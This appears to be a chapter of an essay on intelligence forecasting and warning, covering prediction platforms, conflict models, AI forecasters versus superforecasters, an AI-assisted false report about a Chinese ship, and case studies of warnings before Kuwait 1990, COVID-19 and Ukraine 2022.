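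### What became of the platforms

The American market closed in about 2020. Laura Resnick Samotin, Jeffrey Friedman and Michael Horowitz later interviewed national security professionals about why the agencies had never made such forecasts a regular part of their reporting. The interviewees mainly cited bureaucratic politics, decision makers' lack of interest in probabilities, and ignorance of what the platforms could do. Ciocca and colleagues add that some officials feared for their careers or for the standing of subject experts.

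The questions were also part of the problem. The Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence* notes that the IARPA tournaments needed many questions that were easy to write and score, which made the questions less relevant to policy. It proposes that officials who will use the forecasts help write the questions. That would probably help forecasting in government more than another gain in accuracy, because even an accurate forecast is of little use to a minister if it doesn't bear on a decision she has to make.

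Britain started its own forecasting platform, Cosmic Bazaar, in April 2020. Within a year, 1,300 people from 41 government departments and several allied countries had made more than 10,000 forecasts on questions such as whether China would invade Taiwan by a given date, according to The Economist. About 200 of them took part regularly. Participants could use only public information, which let many more officials join but excluded the classified information that analysts are supposed to add. The government has since said little in public about the platform, so outsiders cannot judge how accurate it is or whether ministers use it.

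### Statistical forecasts of conflict

Analysts use statistical models to identify conditions that came before past conflicts and measure how strongly they are present now. The best-known American effort, the CIA-funded Political Instability Task Force, began in 1994 as the State Failure Task Force. Its model, which Jack Goldstone and colleagues published in 2010, used only four inputs: the type of government, infant mortality, armed conflict in neighbouring states, and state-led discrimination against a minority. With data from 1955 to 2003, the model was over 80% accurate in distinguishing countries that would suffer civil war or a similar collapse within two years from those that would stay stable.

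That figure is easy to misread because such collapses are rare. Suppose 3 of 160 countries will have one, and the model correctly classifies 80% of the countries that will and 80% of those that won't. On average, it will flag 2.4 of the 3, but also about 31 of the other 157.

| | Will collapse | Will stay stable |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 2.4 | 31.4 |
| Not flagged | 0.6 | 125.6 |

Only about 7% of the flagged countries will collapse. A list of 34 countries is still useful for deciding where to assign analysts, but no government could act on it directly. Because infant mortality and the type of government change slowly, the list will also look much the same every year and give little idea of when a war might start.

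ViEWS, a project of Uppsala University in Sweden and the Peace Research Institute Oslo, predicts deaths in armed conflict up to three years ahead and updates its forecasts every month. It makes forecasts for countries and, in Africa and the Middle East, for squares about 55 kilometres across. Its models use data on recent fighting in and near each area, as well as on population, the economy, political institutions and drought.

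Recent fighting is by far the most useful of these inputs, which makes the models look better at forecasting new wars than they are. For example, 30 of 170 countries might have a conflict this year. Next year, three of those conflicts might end and three might begin elsewhere. A model that predicts no change would be right about 164 countries, or 96%, but would miss every new war.

Hannes Mueller and Christopher Rauh call forecasting in countries without recent violence the "hard problem" of conflict prediction. They found that the topics in news articles help there, although outbreaks remain much harder to predict than continued fighting. News can also help predict unrest in the nearer term. Ciocca and colleagues mention an IARPA-era programme that received credit for predicting the 2013 protests in Brazil and the 2014 protests in Venezuela.

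Wars between states are even harder to predict, because there have been few since 1945 to train a model on. Before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the strongest evidence was Russia's troop buildup and what intelligence agencies had learned of its plans, which these models do not use. An analyst can still start from a model's estimate. If a model estimates a 12% chance of civil war in a country and the analyst estimates 2%, the analyst should be able to name the facts that explain the difference.

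### AI systems against skilled forecasters

AI systems have improved much faster than statistical models. *ForecastBench* (2024), a test in which AI systems and people forecast events that have not happened yet, originally found that expert forecasters beat the best language model. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that superforecasters were still ahead in autumn 2025, with a Brier score of 0.081 against 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5. They also mention that the pollster Nate Silver expected AI to need 10 to 15 years to catch up, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected one or two.

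Cowen's guess looks much better now. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were no longer statistically distinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, filters the results and asks several language models for a forecast. Another model then examines their reasoning and gives the final probability.

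In September, AI systems took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup, a four-month contest open to people and machines. The developer of the winning system spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it, the Hindustan Times reports.

The newest comparison, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), uses stronger human opponents than earlier ones. It compares a team of the ten best AI systems with ten of Metaculus's professional forecasters. The table shows the AI team's average score per question relative to the professionals, where zero means a tie.

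| Season | AI team's score |
|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap is so small that it could easily be chance. Four of the ten professionals beat every individual AI system, so the best people may have kept a lead, but few agencies employ anyone that good. An answer from superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while FutureSearch, an AI forecasting company, charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. At that price, an office could get an outside probability for every forecast in its register. It would need to run the system on its own secure computers, though, because a list of its questions would show what the government is worried about.

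### What the comparisons leave out

Good Judgment, the company that grew out of Tetlock's project, sells human forecasts and disputes the claim of parity. Its *Not So Fast* objects that ForecastBench compares new AI systems with forecasts that superforecasters made in 2024, mostly alone and with little updating. The objection is fair. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that the comparison grows less reliable with time and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Good Judgment also said that Metaculus's professional forecasters beat AI "by a large margin" every quarter, which was roughly true until mid-2025 but is inconsistent with both 2026 results.

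Its point about copying matters more for intelligence work. When GPT-4.5 could see prediction-market prices, its forecasts correlated almost perfectly with them (0.994). In a Financial Times test on US interest rates, an AI system did as well as the market but, according to its own explanation, had relied heavily on market-based trackers. Intelligence agencies mostly need forecasts on questions that have no market, such as whether a general will obey an order, so they should test AI systems on such questions, with market prices hidden.

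Time horizons are another gap. According to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, the ForecastBench questions with known answers are mostly those with the shortest horizons.

Policymakers also want conditional forecasts, such as how the chance of war would change if they sent troops. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year ago. Experts there thought in November 2026 that the systems had improved but were still behind the best superforecasters. These forecasts are hard to check because a government either sends the troops or does not, so only the forecast for the choice it made can be compared with what happened.

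### When the answers leak into the test

A developer can test an AI forecaster quickly by asking it about past events. But if the model was trained on text written after an event, it may already have learned the outcome. A model trained in 2024, for example, will do very well at predicting Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Researchers call this leakage. It can happen even with a model trained before the event, if the model searches the web and finds a page that has an old date but was updated later. The choice of questions can also reveal the answers, because people rarely write questions about coups in countries where nothing happened.

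ForecastBench avoids the problem by using only questions about the future. Forecasting companies often give their systems a snapshot of old data instead, see how well they predict what followed, adjust them and try again. This is a quick way to improve a system, but if even a little later information leaks into the snapshot, a useless adjustment can look like a major improvement.

An agency's register of old forecasts is therefore a poor test for a new model, except where the outcomes are still secret. The agency should record the model's probabilities on live questions alongside those of its analysts, and compare the two once the outcomes are known. That takes months, and by then a newer model will probably have replaced the one being tested. Questions that resolve within a few weeks would give a faster but narrower test.

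### How agencies use AI

In April 2026, the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said that the agency had used AI to create an intelligence report without human involvement. He expects "AI co-workers" in all of the agency's analytic platforms within two years, according to Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026). The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms* reports that the CIA tested 300 AI projects in the previous year and wants the assistants to help draft assessments, check findings and spot trends. Ellis said that people would still make the important decisions. Neither the report's subject nor its accuracy is public, so its creation is not evidence that AI-written intelligence reports are reliable.

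DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI* that CIA director John Ratcliffe argues for moving fast because no approach to new technology is free of risk. The British government has also used an outside supplier, the London forecasting company Mantic, according to The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*.

Much of this is sensible. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, estimates that a system can do a week of his research in half an hour. For one forecasting question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. Few intelligence offices have an analyst who could do that at short notice.

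### The Chinese ship

Language models also state false things in the same confident tone as true ones. In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an American military intelligence report said that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The report was false, and the military had used AI for it, according to *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), which CNN published in September.

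An analyst at Special Operations Command entered information about a Chinese ship's cargo into a chatbot, which combined it with public sources and secret intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report, and sent it out. According to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were already in the air when officials looked more closely at the report and found the mistake.

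The account relies on unnamed sources. CNN could not establish what the cargo was, and the Pentagon did not comment. One source said the report "almost started a war", which is hard to judge from outside, since China might have only protested. But the sequence is believable, and much of it resembles what happened with the Iraq estimate. In both cases, a weak claim reached decision makers in a form that hid where it came from, though this one seems to have needed only a chatbot and a template, while Curveball's reports took years to do their damage.

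According to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*, officials said the US government had no single standard for checking information that AI produces. A basic standard would require each factual claim to link to the original record and name the person who read it. In this case, someone would have had to compare the cargo list with the claim before the aircraft took off. RAND researchers did something similar for a 2026 study that language models had largely drafted. They found wrong dates, misattributed quotations and references to nonexistent papers, and each co-author then checked every reference. This checking uses up some of the time that AI saves, so agencies could reserve the full check for reports that might lead to the use of force.

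### Shared errors and lost training

If several agencies use the same model, their agreement means less. Suppose three agencies each have a 10% chance of misjudging a question. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least two are wrong is

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%

If three agencies all take their answer from one model that is wrong 10% of the time, the chance that all three are wrong is 10%, but the reader sees three agencies in agreement. The same problem arises when two reports come from a single informant.

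Buying AI systems from different companies only partly reduces the risk of shared errors. Elliot Kim and colleagues found in 2025 that when two language models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time on one set of tests. Adding more systems does not help if most of them perform poorly. In the Metaculus contest, a team of all 274 AI systems scored −12.08 against the professionals, far worse than the ten best. At least one office should therefore reach its judgement before it sees any model's output.

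The damage to training would take longer to show. New analysts have traditionally learned by reading raw reports and writing first drafts for a senior colleague to criticise. If AI writes the drafts, an agency may save money for ten years and then have few people who can tell a good draft from a bad one. There is no direct evidence of this among intelligence analysts yet. The closest evidence comes from medicine. A 2025 study of experienced doctors in Poland found that after their clinics introduced AI, the share of colonoscopies in which they detected growths without its help fell from 28% to 22%. The study was not a randomised experiment, and other things may have changed at the same time, but the drop was large enough to take seriously.

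An easy safeguard is for junior analysts to write their own judgement before comparing it with the AI's. This also gives the office separate scores for the analyst, the model and the two together, which it needs to tell whether the model is helping.

### Long-range questions about technology

All of these methods struggle with events that are rare, distant or unprecedented. Forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people, show why. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), the RAND study with the AI-written drafts, reviewed the main approaches.

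| Approach | Earlier central estimate | Later central estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Surveys of AI researchers | 2060 (asked in 2022) | 2047 (asked in 2023) |
| Forecasters on Metaculus | About 2070 (in 2020) | About 2033 (in early 2026) |
| A model comparing computing power with the human brain | About 2050 (in 2020) | About 2030 (with newer trends) |

All three have moved in the same direction, which Sarma and colleagues treat as a stronger signal than any one of them. This may give the agreement too much weight, because the forecasters and surveyed researchers have watched the same new models appear and read much of the same commentary. The definitions also differ, and Metaculus uses a less demanding one. Wording alone can change the estimate by decades. In the 2023 survey, the central estimate was 2047 for machines outperforming people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

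A more serious problem is that none of these methods has a track record on this question. A group that is well calibrated three months ahead may not be well calibrated twenty years ahead, and nobody will be able to check in time to help. The closest thing to a test is a 2022 tournament on long-term risks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate on 38 questions with answers by mid-2025. Both groups underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and the experts 8.6%, that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. One surprise does not discredit a forecaster, but it is a reason not to treat superforecasters as authorities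 on technology they do not follow.

Statistical models have no past cases of a new weapon to learn from, but they can extend a trend. Sarma and colleagues cite measurements of the longest tasks that AI systems can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long the tasks take people. That length has doubled about every seven months since 2019 and was nearly five hours in December 2025. To reach 80 hours, or two working weeks, it would have to double four times. That would take until spring 2028 if each doubling took seven months, or until spring 2027 if each took four. If the trend continues and the tests resemble real work, an analyst can use such a calculation to say which measurement would change the estimate.

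Forecasting groups can answer smaller questions that lead up to a larger one. An office that wants to know whether a country will have a new kind of weapon by 2040 can ask each year whether that country will open a certain factory or pass a certain test within 12 months. After a few years, the office will know which forecasters understand the subject. AI systems make it affordable to ask hundreds of such questions and repeat them every week, so that analysts can investigate any unexpected jump in the answers.

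RAND's main advice is to use long-range forecasts to choose which futures to prepare for, instead of planning around one date. Governments already plan for a war over Taiwan without agreeing on its probability. They can do the same for a sudden advance in AI, and decide now which events would make them revise the plan. Sarma and colleagues suggest two such events: AI systems independently completing software projects that last several weeks, and AI automating more than half of AI research.

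## Getting a warning acted on

Deciding in advance which events should change a plan helps only if leaders respond when one happens, and often they don't. Proctor (2024) argues in *The Warning Renaissance* that a warning, unlike ordinary analysis, is meant to prompt a decision. Analysts can judge a danger correctly and still fail to prompt one.

### Betts on why failures persist

In *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), the American political scientist Richard Betts argued that major intelligence failures come mainly from the psychology of leaders, and less from analysts overlooking information. Leaders often hear a correct estimate and dismiss it. Betts therefore thought that reorganising the agencies could not prevent such failures.

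Many reforms also replace one problem with another. After the Cyprus crisis of 1974, a Senate committee criticised officials for reading the latest raw reports instead of finished analysis. Before the October 1973 war in the Middle East, officials had made the opposite mistake by ignoring raw warning signs because analysts had concluded in their finished work that war was unlikely. A rule favouring either kind of reporting would have helped in one case and done harm in the other.

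Devil's advocates and competing teams give busy leaders more to read. Betts recalled that even as a junior member of the National Security Council staff, he never had time to read all the intelligence relevant to his work. And when experts disagree, a leader who is not an expert has little basis for choosing between them.

Wirtz (2024), in *Are Intelligence Failures Still Inevitable?*, draws from Betts the propositions that accurate signals are always available before a major failure and that failures are inevitable. Even if some failures are inevitable, governments may be able to make them rarer, but learning how requires studying the warnings that worked.

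### Dahl on what works

In *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013), Erik Dahl, a former US Navy intelligence officer, compared intelligence failures with successes. He found that imagination and better analysis mattered less than whether the intelligence about the attack was precise and tactical, and whether decision makers were willing to listen and act.

The Battle of Midway is one of his successes. In spring 1942, American codebreakers suspected that "AF", the name Japanese messages gave to Japan's next target, meant Midway. They had the base there report a broken water plant in a message that Japan could read, and soon intercepted a Japanese report that AF was short of water. Admiral Chester Nimitz believed his codebreakers over doubters in Washington and sent his aircraft carriers to wait near Midway, where they sank four Japanese carriers. The Navy's warning before Pearl Harbor had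 been much less precise.

Precise intelligence is easiest to get when someone can read the enemy's messages or infiltrate a group, but it often comes late. In the successes Dahl describes, the defenders could also stop the attack themselves, by ambushing a fleet or arresting plotters. A government that can only try to persuade the attacker to hold back may fail even with a precise warning and attentive leaders.

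### How likely a threat has to be

A leader does not need to think an attack likely before taking precautions. Suppose that a precaution costs 1 and prevents a loss of 50. If the chance of attack is p, doing nothing costs 50p on average, so acting is cheaper when

50p > 1, or p > 2%

If exactly 2% of alarms are correct, 49 of every 50 are false. Fifty precautions cost 50 in total and prevent one loss of 50, so the government breaks even. If the precaution prevents only half of the loss, the break-even rate doubles to 4%.

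Few leaders would tolerate 49 false alarms, and someone who always dismisses warnings can seem wise for years. Betts repeats a story about a British Foreign Office official who served from 1903 to 1950. Worried colleagues predicted war every year, and he boasted that he had been wrong only twice in denying it.

It is reasonable to lose some trust in analysts when their warnings come to nothing. Imagine a minister who thinks there is an 80% chance that her analysts are good. If they are, each warning means a 4% chance of attack. If they aren't, their warnings mean nothing. She puts the chance of attack at 0.8 × 4% = 3.2%, so she acts. Each warning that comes to nothing should lower her opinion of the analysts slightly. After 34 of them, she should think it only 50% likely that the analysts are good, which lowers the chance of attack to 2%, and acting is no longer worthwhile. But even good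 analysts have a 25% chance (0.96³⁴) of seeing their first 34 warnings come to nothing, and most ministers would stop listening much sooner. Israel's chief of staff, David Elazar, lost so much credibility over a single false alarm in May 1973 that he could not persuade his colleagues that October, when he was right.

A successful warning can also look like a false alarm, because an attacker who has lost surprise may call off the attack. In 1961, Iraq claimed Kuwait, Britain sent troops there, and Iraq did not invade. *When Will We Listen?* (Mitzel, 1997) credits Britain with judging the threat correctly, but some historians doubt that Iraq was about to invade.

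Leaders also have their own careers to consider. A former US intelligence officer pointed out in The Cipher Brief in June 2026 that a leader who acts on a false alarm takes the blame personally, while many people share the blame for ignoring a true one. If a leader feels only 20 of the 50 loss, and a false alarm brings embarrassment worth 5, she will act only when

20p > 1 + 5(1 − p), or p > 24%

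Her country would be better off acting at 2%.

### Kuwait, 1990

On 17 July 1990, Saddam Hussein publicly threatened Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates over their oil production. Within days, US intelligence saw Iraqi armoured divisions moving towards Kuwait. Charles Allen, the national intelligence officer for warning, concluded about a week before the invasion that Iraq would attack. On 25 July he put the chance of some military operation above 60%. He said the force was much larger than Iraq needed to seize the disputed oil field. But he could not persuade the president's advisers, who relied on Arab leaders' assurances that Saddam was bluffing.

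Bruce Riedel, then at the CIA, gives a similar account in the Brookings Institution's *The Kuwait Crisis 25 Years Later* (2015). He says the White House was getting "pretty dire warnings" from its intelligence specialists, but President George H. W. Bush thought Arab leaders who knew Saddam probably understood him better. The United States had no agents in Iraq who could settle the question. James Baker, the secretary of state, later wrote that nobody had expected the invasion because no realistic calculation of Saddam's interests pointed to it.

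Riedel has a reason to defend his old agency, and the warnings were less consistent than he suggests. *A Chronology of Defense Intelligence in the Gulf War* (Shellum, 1997) shows that the Defense Intelligence Agency contradicted itself for most of the crisis.

| Date | The agency's written assessments | Its warning officers and alert system |
|---|---|---|
| 19–20 July | Iraq is unlikely to use significant force | The Middle East officer tells the director that this is "not a rehearsal" |
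| 25 July | Iraq is unlikely to use force, but could take all of Kuwait in five days | The agency raises its alert to the second-highest level |
| 27 July | Tensions are subsiding | Officers tell Kuwait's ambassador that Iraq is going to invade |
| 30 July | Some military action is likely if Kuwait stands firm | The Middle East officer says that Iraq is not bluffing |
| 1 August | | The agency goes to the highest level and warns that invasion is imminent |

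Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990. Right up to the invasion, the consensus within the US government was that it was unlikely, according to CNAS (2015), a Washington think tank. Haass (2015), then the National Security Council's top Middle East specialist, also recalls that most of the administration thought Saddam was bluffing. A president who read everything would have found support both for expecting an invasion and for believing it was a bluff.

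The alert levels did not help him choose, because they measured how concerned the intelligence agencies were. Raising the level brought more satellite coverage and more analysts but required no decision from the White House. On 25 July, senators asked an analyst what signs would indicate an invasion, and the analyst replied that they had already appeared. The next day, Kuwait partly stood down its forces because the oil talks seemed to be going well.

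The US military was rehearsing the defence of the Arabian Peninsula that same week. The rehearsal gave it a plan for responding to an invasion, but acting on Allen's warning required a plan to prevent one. The United States had sent tanker aircraft to an exercise in the Emirates as a show of support, and it could also have promised publicly to defend Kuwait. That promise might not have stopped Saddam, but with a 60% chance of invasion it was worth considering.

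Mitzel argues that Saddam's speeches alone should have made the invasion look nearly certain by 17 July. This claim is too strong, because Mitzel studied only speeches that came before a known invasion. Saddam made many threats. In April, for example, he said he would burn half of Israel if it attacked Iraq. A fair test would also count the threats that did not lead to an attack.

### COVID-19, early 2020

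The United States had plenty of general warnings about pandemics. In 2019, federal and state officials rehearsed their response to a fictional influenza outbreak from China that killed 586,000 Americans, and found that they were unsure who was in charge. When a real outbreak began in Wuhan that December, the first official statements were reassuring. On 14 January 2020, the World Health Organization passed on a preliminary Chinese finding of no clear evidence that the virus spread between people. China confirmed six days later that it did. President Trump said on 22 January that the United States had it "totally under control".

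Accounts differ on what Trump's advisers had told him. The White House said that intelligence officials first briefed him on 23 January and told him that the virus might spread globally but was not deadly for most people. The Washington Post reported that his daily briefs carried warnings more than a dozen times in January and February, but ODNI disputed the details. Bob Woodward writes in *Rage* that the national security adviser, Robert O'Brien, told Trump on 28 January that the virus would be the biggest national security threat of his presidency. ABC News reported that a military medical intelligence centre had warned of the outbreak in November 2019, but the centre's director said that no such report existed.

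The briefs are still secret, so outsiders cannot tell how clear the January warnings were. But the president knew the virus was dangerous by 7 February, when he told Woodward in a recorded interview that it was deadlier than even a severe flu. He later said he had played it down in public to avoid a panic. A clearer intelligence report would probably have changed little by that point.

Delay is especially harmful in an epidemic. If infections double every three days, waiting two weeks for better evidence means about 25 times as many infections. Closing schools and businesses is so expensive that leaders had reason to want strong evidence first, but cheaper measures needed much less evidence. Taiwan began inspecting passengers on flights from Wuhan on 31 December, the day Wuhan announced the outbreak, and recorded only seven deaths from COVID-19 in 2020. Taiwan had other advantages, including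 its experience of the SARS epidemic in 2003, but the inspections would have been worth their small cost even if the outbreak had faded away.

### Ukraine, 2021 and 2022

By autumn 2021, US intelligence agencies had concluded that Vladimir Putin was preparing a large attack on Ukraine. Bick and Potter (2026), in *Recalibrating U.S. Intelligence Strategy for an Uncertain Global Order*, note that the agencies did so only after obtaining specific intelligence on Moscow's plans. Putin's essay that summer on the unity of Russians and Ukrainians had alarmed analysts but had not convinced them that an invasion was imminent. This supports Dahl's view that precise intelligence is what persuades people.

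Copple (2024) reports in *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* that American and British agencies warned their governments three months before Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. The two governments then took the unusual step of publishing much of what they knew. In December, US officials described a Russian plan involving up to 175,000 troops. In January, Britain named a Ukrainian politician whom it said Moscow was considering as a puppet leader. In February, the United States said that Russia might film a fake Ukrainian attack as a pretext for war. The CIA's director, William Burns, had already gone to Moscow before these disclosures to deliver a warning in person.

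Russia invaded anyway, on 24 February 2022. But publishing the intelligence probably helped Ukraine's allies prepare. Anyone could check the troop build-up on commercial satellite images, though Good Authority pointed out before the invasion that these could not show Putin's motives. Allied governments worked out sanctions in advance, and within days of the invasion they froze much of the Russian central bank's reserves. They might have united without the disclosures, since an invasion on that scale needed little explanation, but they would have had less time to plan.

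The Cipher Brief's author complains that the most important sanctions and most of the weapons came only after the invasion. American officials said at the time that imposing sanctions early would remove their power to deter Russia. That is a fair reason to delay sanctions but a weaker reason to delay weapons, which take time to deliver and learn to use. The author also led a company's intelligence team that predicted the start of the war to within 24 hours. The company moved its staff out of danger, which it could do without persuading allies or deterring anyone.

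Several European services saw the same troops and drew a different conclusion. France's top general, Thierry Burkhard, said afterwards that French intelligence had thought Russia would lose too much by conquering Ukraine. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv when the invasion began and had to escape overland. Many Europeans also remembered what American and British intelligence had said about Iraq. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, publicly played down the warnings in January because he feared panic would damage the economy. He later said that telling Ukrainians in the autumn to prepare for war would have cost the country $7 billion a month.

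American analysts were right about Putin's intentions but badly underestimated Ukraine's resistance. The top US general, Mark Milley, reportedly told members of Congress that Kyiv could fall within 72 hours. Scott Berrier, who led the Defense Intelligence Agency, admitted in March 2022 that he had wrongly doubted the Ukrainians' will to fight. Langan Riekhof and Lin think that outside observers did not account for how much Ukraine had prepared since Russia's first invasion in 2014. The French were more accurate about how hard the conquest would be, but wrongly assumed that Putin saw it the same way.

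Misjudging how well a country will resist an invasion affects the decision to send aid as much as misjudging the chance of invasion does. If aid costs 1 unit and would prevent half of a 50-unit loss, it is worth sending once the chance of invasion exceeds 4%. If analysts expect the country to collapse anyway and think aid would prevent only 5% of the loss, the threshold rises to 40%. Analysts who warn of war should therefore estimate both how likely the attack is and how much aid would help.

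### Tying warnings to decisions

Copple attended a meeting where US military planners tried to define "unambiguous warning", the clear sign of war that their plan depended on. After more than 90 minutes, they disagreed more than when they began. She concludes that military plans should not require such a sign, and that leaders should be ready to act on ambiguous evidence about an adversary's posture and readiness.

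They can do this by preparing several steps and taking the cheap ones first. The numbers below are invented, and each row shows only the cost and benefit added by that step.

| Prepared step | Extra cost | Extra loss prevented | Worth taking above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall key staff and check the plans | 0.05 | 5 | 1% |
| Move aircraft and supplies to safer places | 1 | 20 | 5% |
| Mobilise troops | 10 | 25 | 40% |

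With a table like this, a warning of a 10% chance of war leads to action without anyone having to declare that war is coming. Most false alarms would have only minor consequences, so leaders would have less reason to lose patience. The drawbacks listed for each step should include the danger of provoking the other side, which may be small for recalling staff and very large for mobilising troops.

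Each warning also needs someone who must answer it. The Cipher Brief article argues that in most governments nobody is responsible for turning a warning into preventive action, and that a specific office-holder should be. That official could reply in writing by a fixed time, choosing to act, to decline, or to wait until a set date for a specific piece of evidence, and would have to give a reason for declining. The replies would later help reviewers find out why a government ignored a warning, which Langan Riekhof and Lin say reviewers should ask. Officials might approve every precaution to protect themselves, so the record should include unnecessary precautions too. Senior leaders would also have to defend people who acted sensibly on a warning that proved false.

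Analysts should brief leaders well before a crisis and ask how much notice each possible response needs. If moving an air defence unit takes three weeks, a warning that gives a 10% probability a month ahead is more useful than a certain one the night before. Analysts and leaders can also agree in advance on which signs would matter, so that they don't have to settle this after the signs appear. Proctor wants warnings to be persuasive as well as explicit, but an analyst who pushes a particular response will seem to have taken sides. Pressing leaders on the danger and the deadline, and leaving the choice of response to them, is safer. Even this approach will fail if leaders punish unwelcome analysis.

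Publishing a warning makes sense when the people who need to act cannot see the secret version, and when their help is worth more than the sources that publication might expose. The warnings about Ukraine met the first condition because dozens of governments had to agree on sanctions. Officials can often reduce the risk by publishing a conclusion that outsiders can check, such as where troops are, without revealing how they learned it.

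### Warning about a technology

A warning about a new technology seldom includes a date, so analysts should start from how long the response would take. For example, a powerful enough quantum computer could break much of the encryption that protects secrets today. A rule from the mathematician Michele Mosca compares how long the information must stay secret, how long it will take to replace the encryption, and how long it will be before such a computer exists. If the first two periods add up to more than the third, the replacement should already have begun. If secrets must last ten years and replacement takes seven, a computer that arrives in 15 years would expose some of them, because an adversary can copy the encrypted messages now and read them later.

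The US government acted on this warning without waiting to know when the threat would arrive. In 2022 it set a goal of removing as much of the risk as feasible by 2035, and in 2024 it published the first standards for replacement encryption. Langan Riekhof and Lin suggest that agencies also rehearse what they would do when old secrets come out.

For other technologies, a measurable event can replace the date. A government worried that software will soon help untrained people design dangerous viruses could decide now what it will do when a system passes a certain test. One possible response is to make companies that sell synthetic DNA check every order and customer. If this cost them $50 million a year and halved the chance of an attack that would do $100 billion of damage, it would be worthwhile when the yearly chance of such an attack was above

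$50 million ÷ (0.5 × $100 billion) = 0.1%

No analyst can reliably distinguish a 0.1% chance from a 0.3% chance, so most of the argument will be about the cost and whether the checks work. The companies know the most about both, and they gain by exaggerating the cost. They have no access to the secret evidence, so the government has a reason to publish what it can.

A rule about a technology can last for decades after the danger has changed, whereas a troop build-up usually ends within months. So the government should set an end date for the rule unless new evidence justifies keeping it. It could also pay for the checks itself, which would give the companies less reason to dispute the warning.

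## Protecting analysts from pressure to reach a wanted answer

A leader who dislikes a warning can press the analysts to change it, publish only the parts that suit her, or replace the people who wrote it. Each of these is politicisation, which means distorting intelligence judgements, or how they are used, to suit a wanted policy. It also harms the leaders who do it, because they can no longer learn much from their analysts' agreement.

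Suppose a president suspects that a foreign government is behind an attack, and that the chance he is right is 50%. Honest analysts get such questions right 80% of the time, so a report that supports him raises the chance to 80%. Now suppose that half of the analysts who would have contradicted him are afraid to, and support him instead. He will get a supporting report in 90% of the cases where he is right and 60% of the cases where he is wrong, so it raises the chance only to

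0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.6) = 60%

A report that contradicts him is as informative as before, but he will see half as many of them.

### The forms pressure takes

| Form | What it might leave in writing | How hard it is to prove |
|---|---|---|
| A direct order to change a judgement | Emails, or drafts that change without new evidence | Easiest, if someone kept the drafts |
| Repeated questioning | A list of requests on one subject | Hard, because careful readers also ask questions |
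| Selective use | A public claim that leaves out doubts in the secret report | Easy once both texts are public |
| Self-censorship | Nothing, or a gap where a report should be | Very hard |
| Promotion and dismissal | Personnel decisions soon after a disputed report | The timing is easy to show, the motive is not |
| Analysts' own policy preferences | Different standards of evidence for similar cases | Hard without comparing many reports |

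A direct order does not always leave a trace. In *What They Want to Hear*, Julia Curlee (2026), a former CIA analyst who later briefed the vice president, describes one she received in Baghdad in March 2005. An hour before a general was due to speak to the president, he sat down at her laptop, deleted a graph that showed attacks rising, and told her to print the rest. She did, and nobody outside the room would have known if she had not written about it.

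It can be hard to tell whether officials who question analysts repeatedly are pressuring them. Sherman Kent wanted analysts to keep their distance from officials, while Robert Gates, who later ran the CIA, warned that officials would not read analysis that ignored their concerns. Officials will ask hard questions about analysis that addresses their concerns, and sometimes they should. The questions become pressure when officials ask them only about reports they dislike. An agency can check for this if it logs every request.

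Drafts can also reveal a pattern that no single case would prove. If neutral reviewers changed 20 judgements on a disputed subject, about half the changes should favour the government's policy. Seventeen or more would do so by chance only about 0.13% of the time. New evidence might explain such a pattern, so someone would still have to read the drafts, but they would know which ones to read.

### What the Iraq inquiries could not see

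In 2004 the Senate Intelligence Committee found no evidence that officials had tried to pressure analysts into changing their judgements on Iraq's weapons. The presidential commission of 2005 agreed. In Britain, the Butler inquiry found no deliberate distortion, but it said that writing a public dossier had strained the Joint Intelligence Committee's neutrality.

Paul Pillar, who oversaw American analysis of the Middle East before the Iraq war, objected in *Foreign Affairs* in 2006 that the inquiries had looked mostly for blatant pressure. He argued that analysts swayed by the general atmosphere might not have noticed, and those who did would have had to admit to bad work. The CIA's ombudsman told the Senate committee that the "hammering" on Iraq was harder than any he had seen in 32 years. The presidential commission had no authority to examine how officials used the intelligence, so it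 could not investigate whether they used it selectively.

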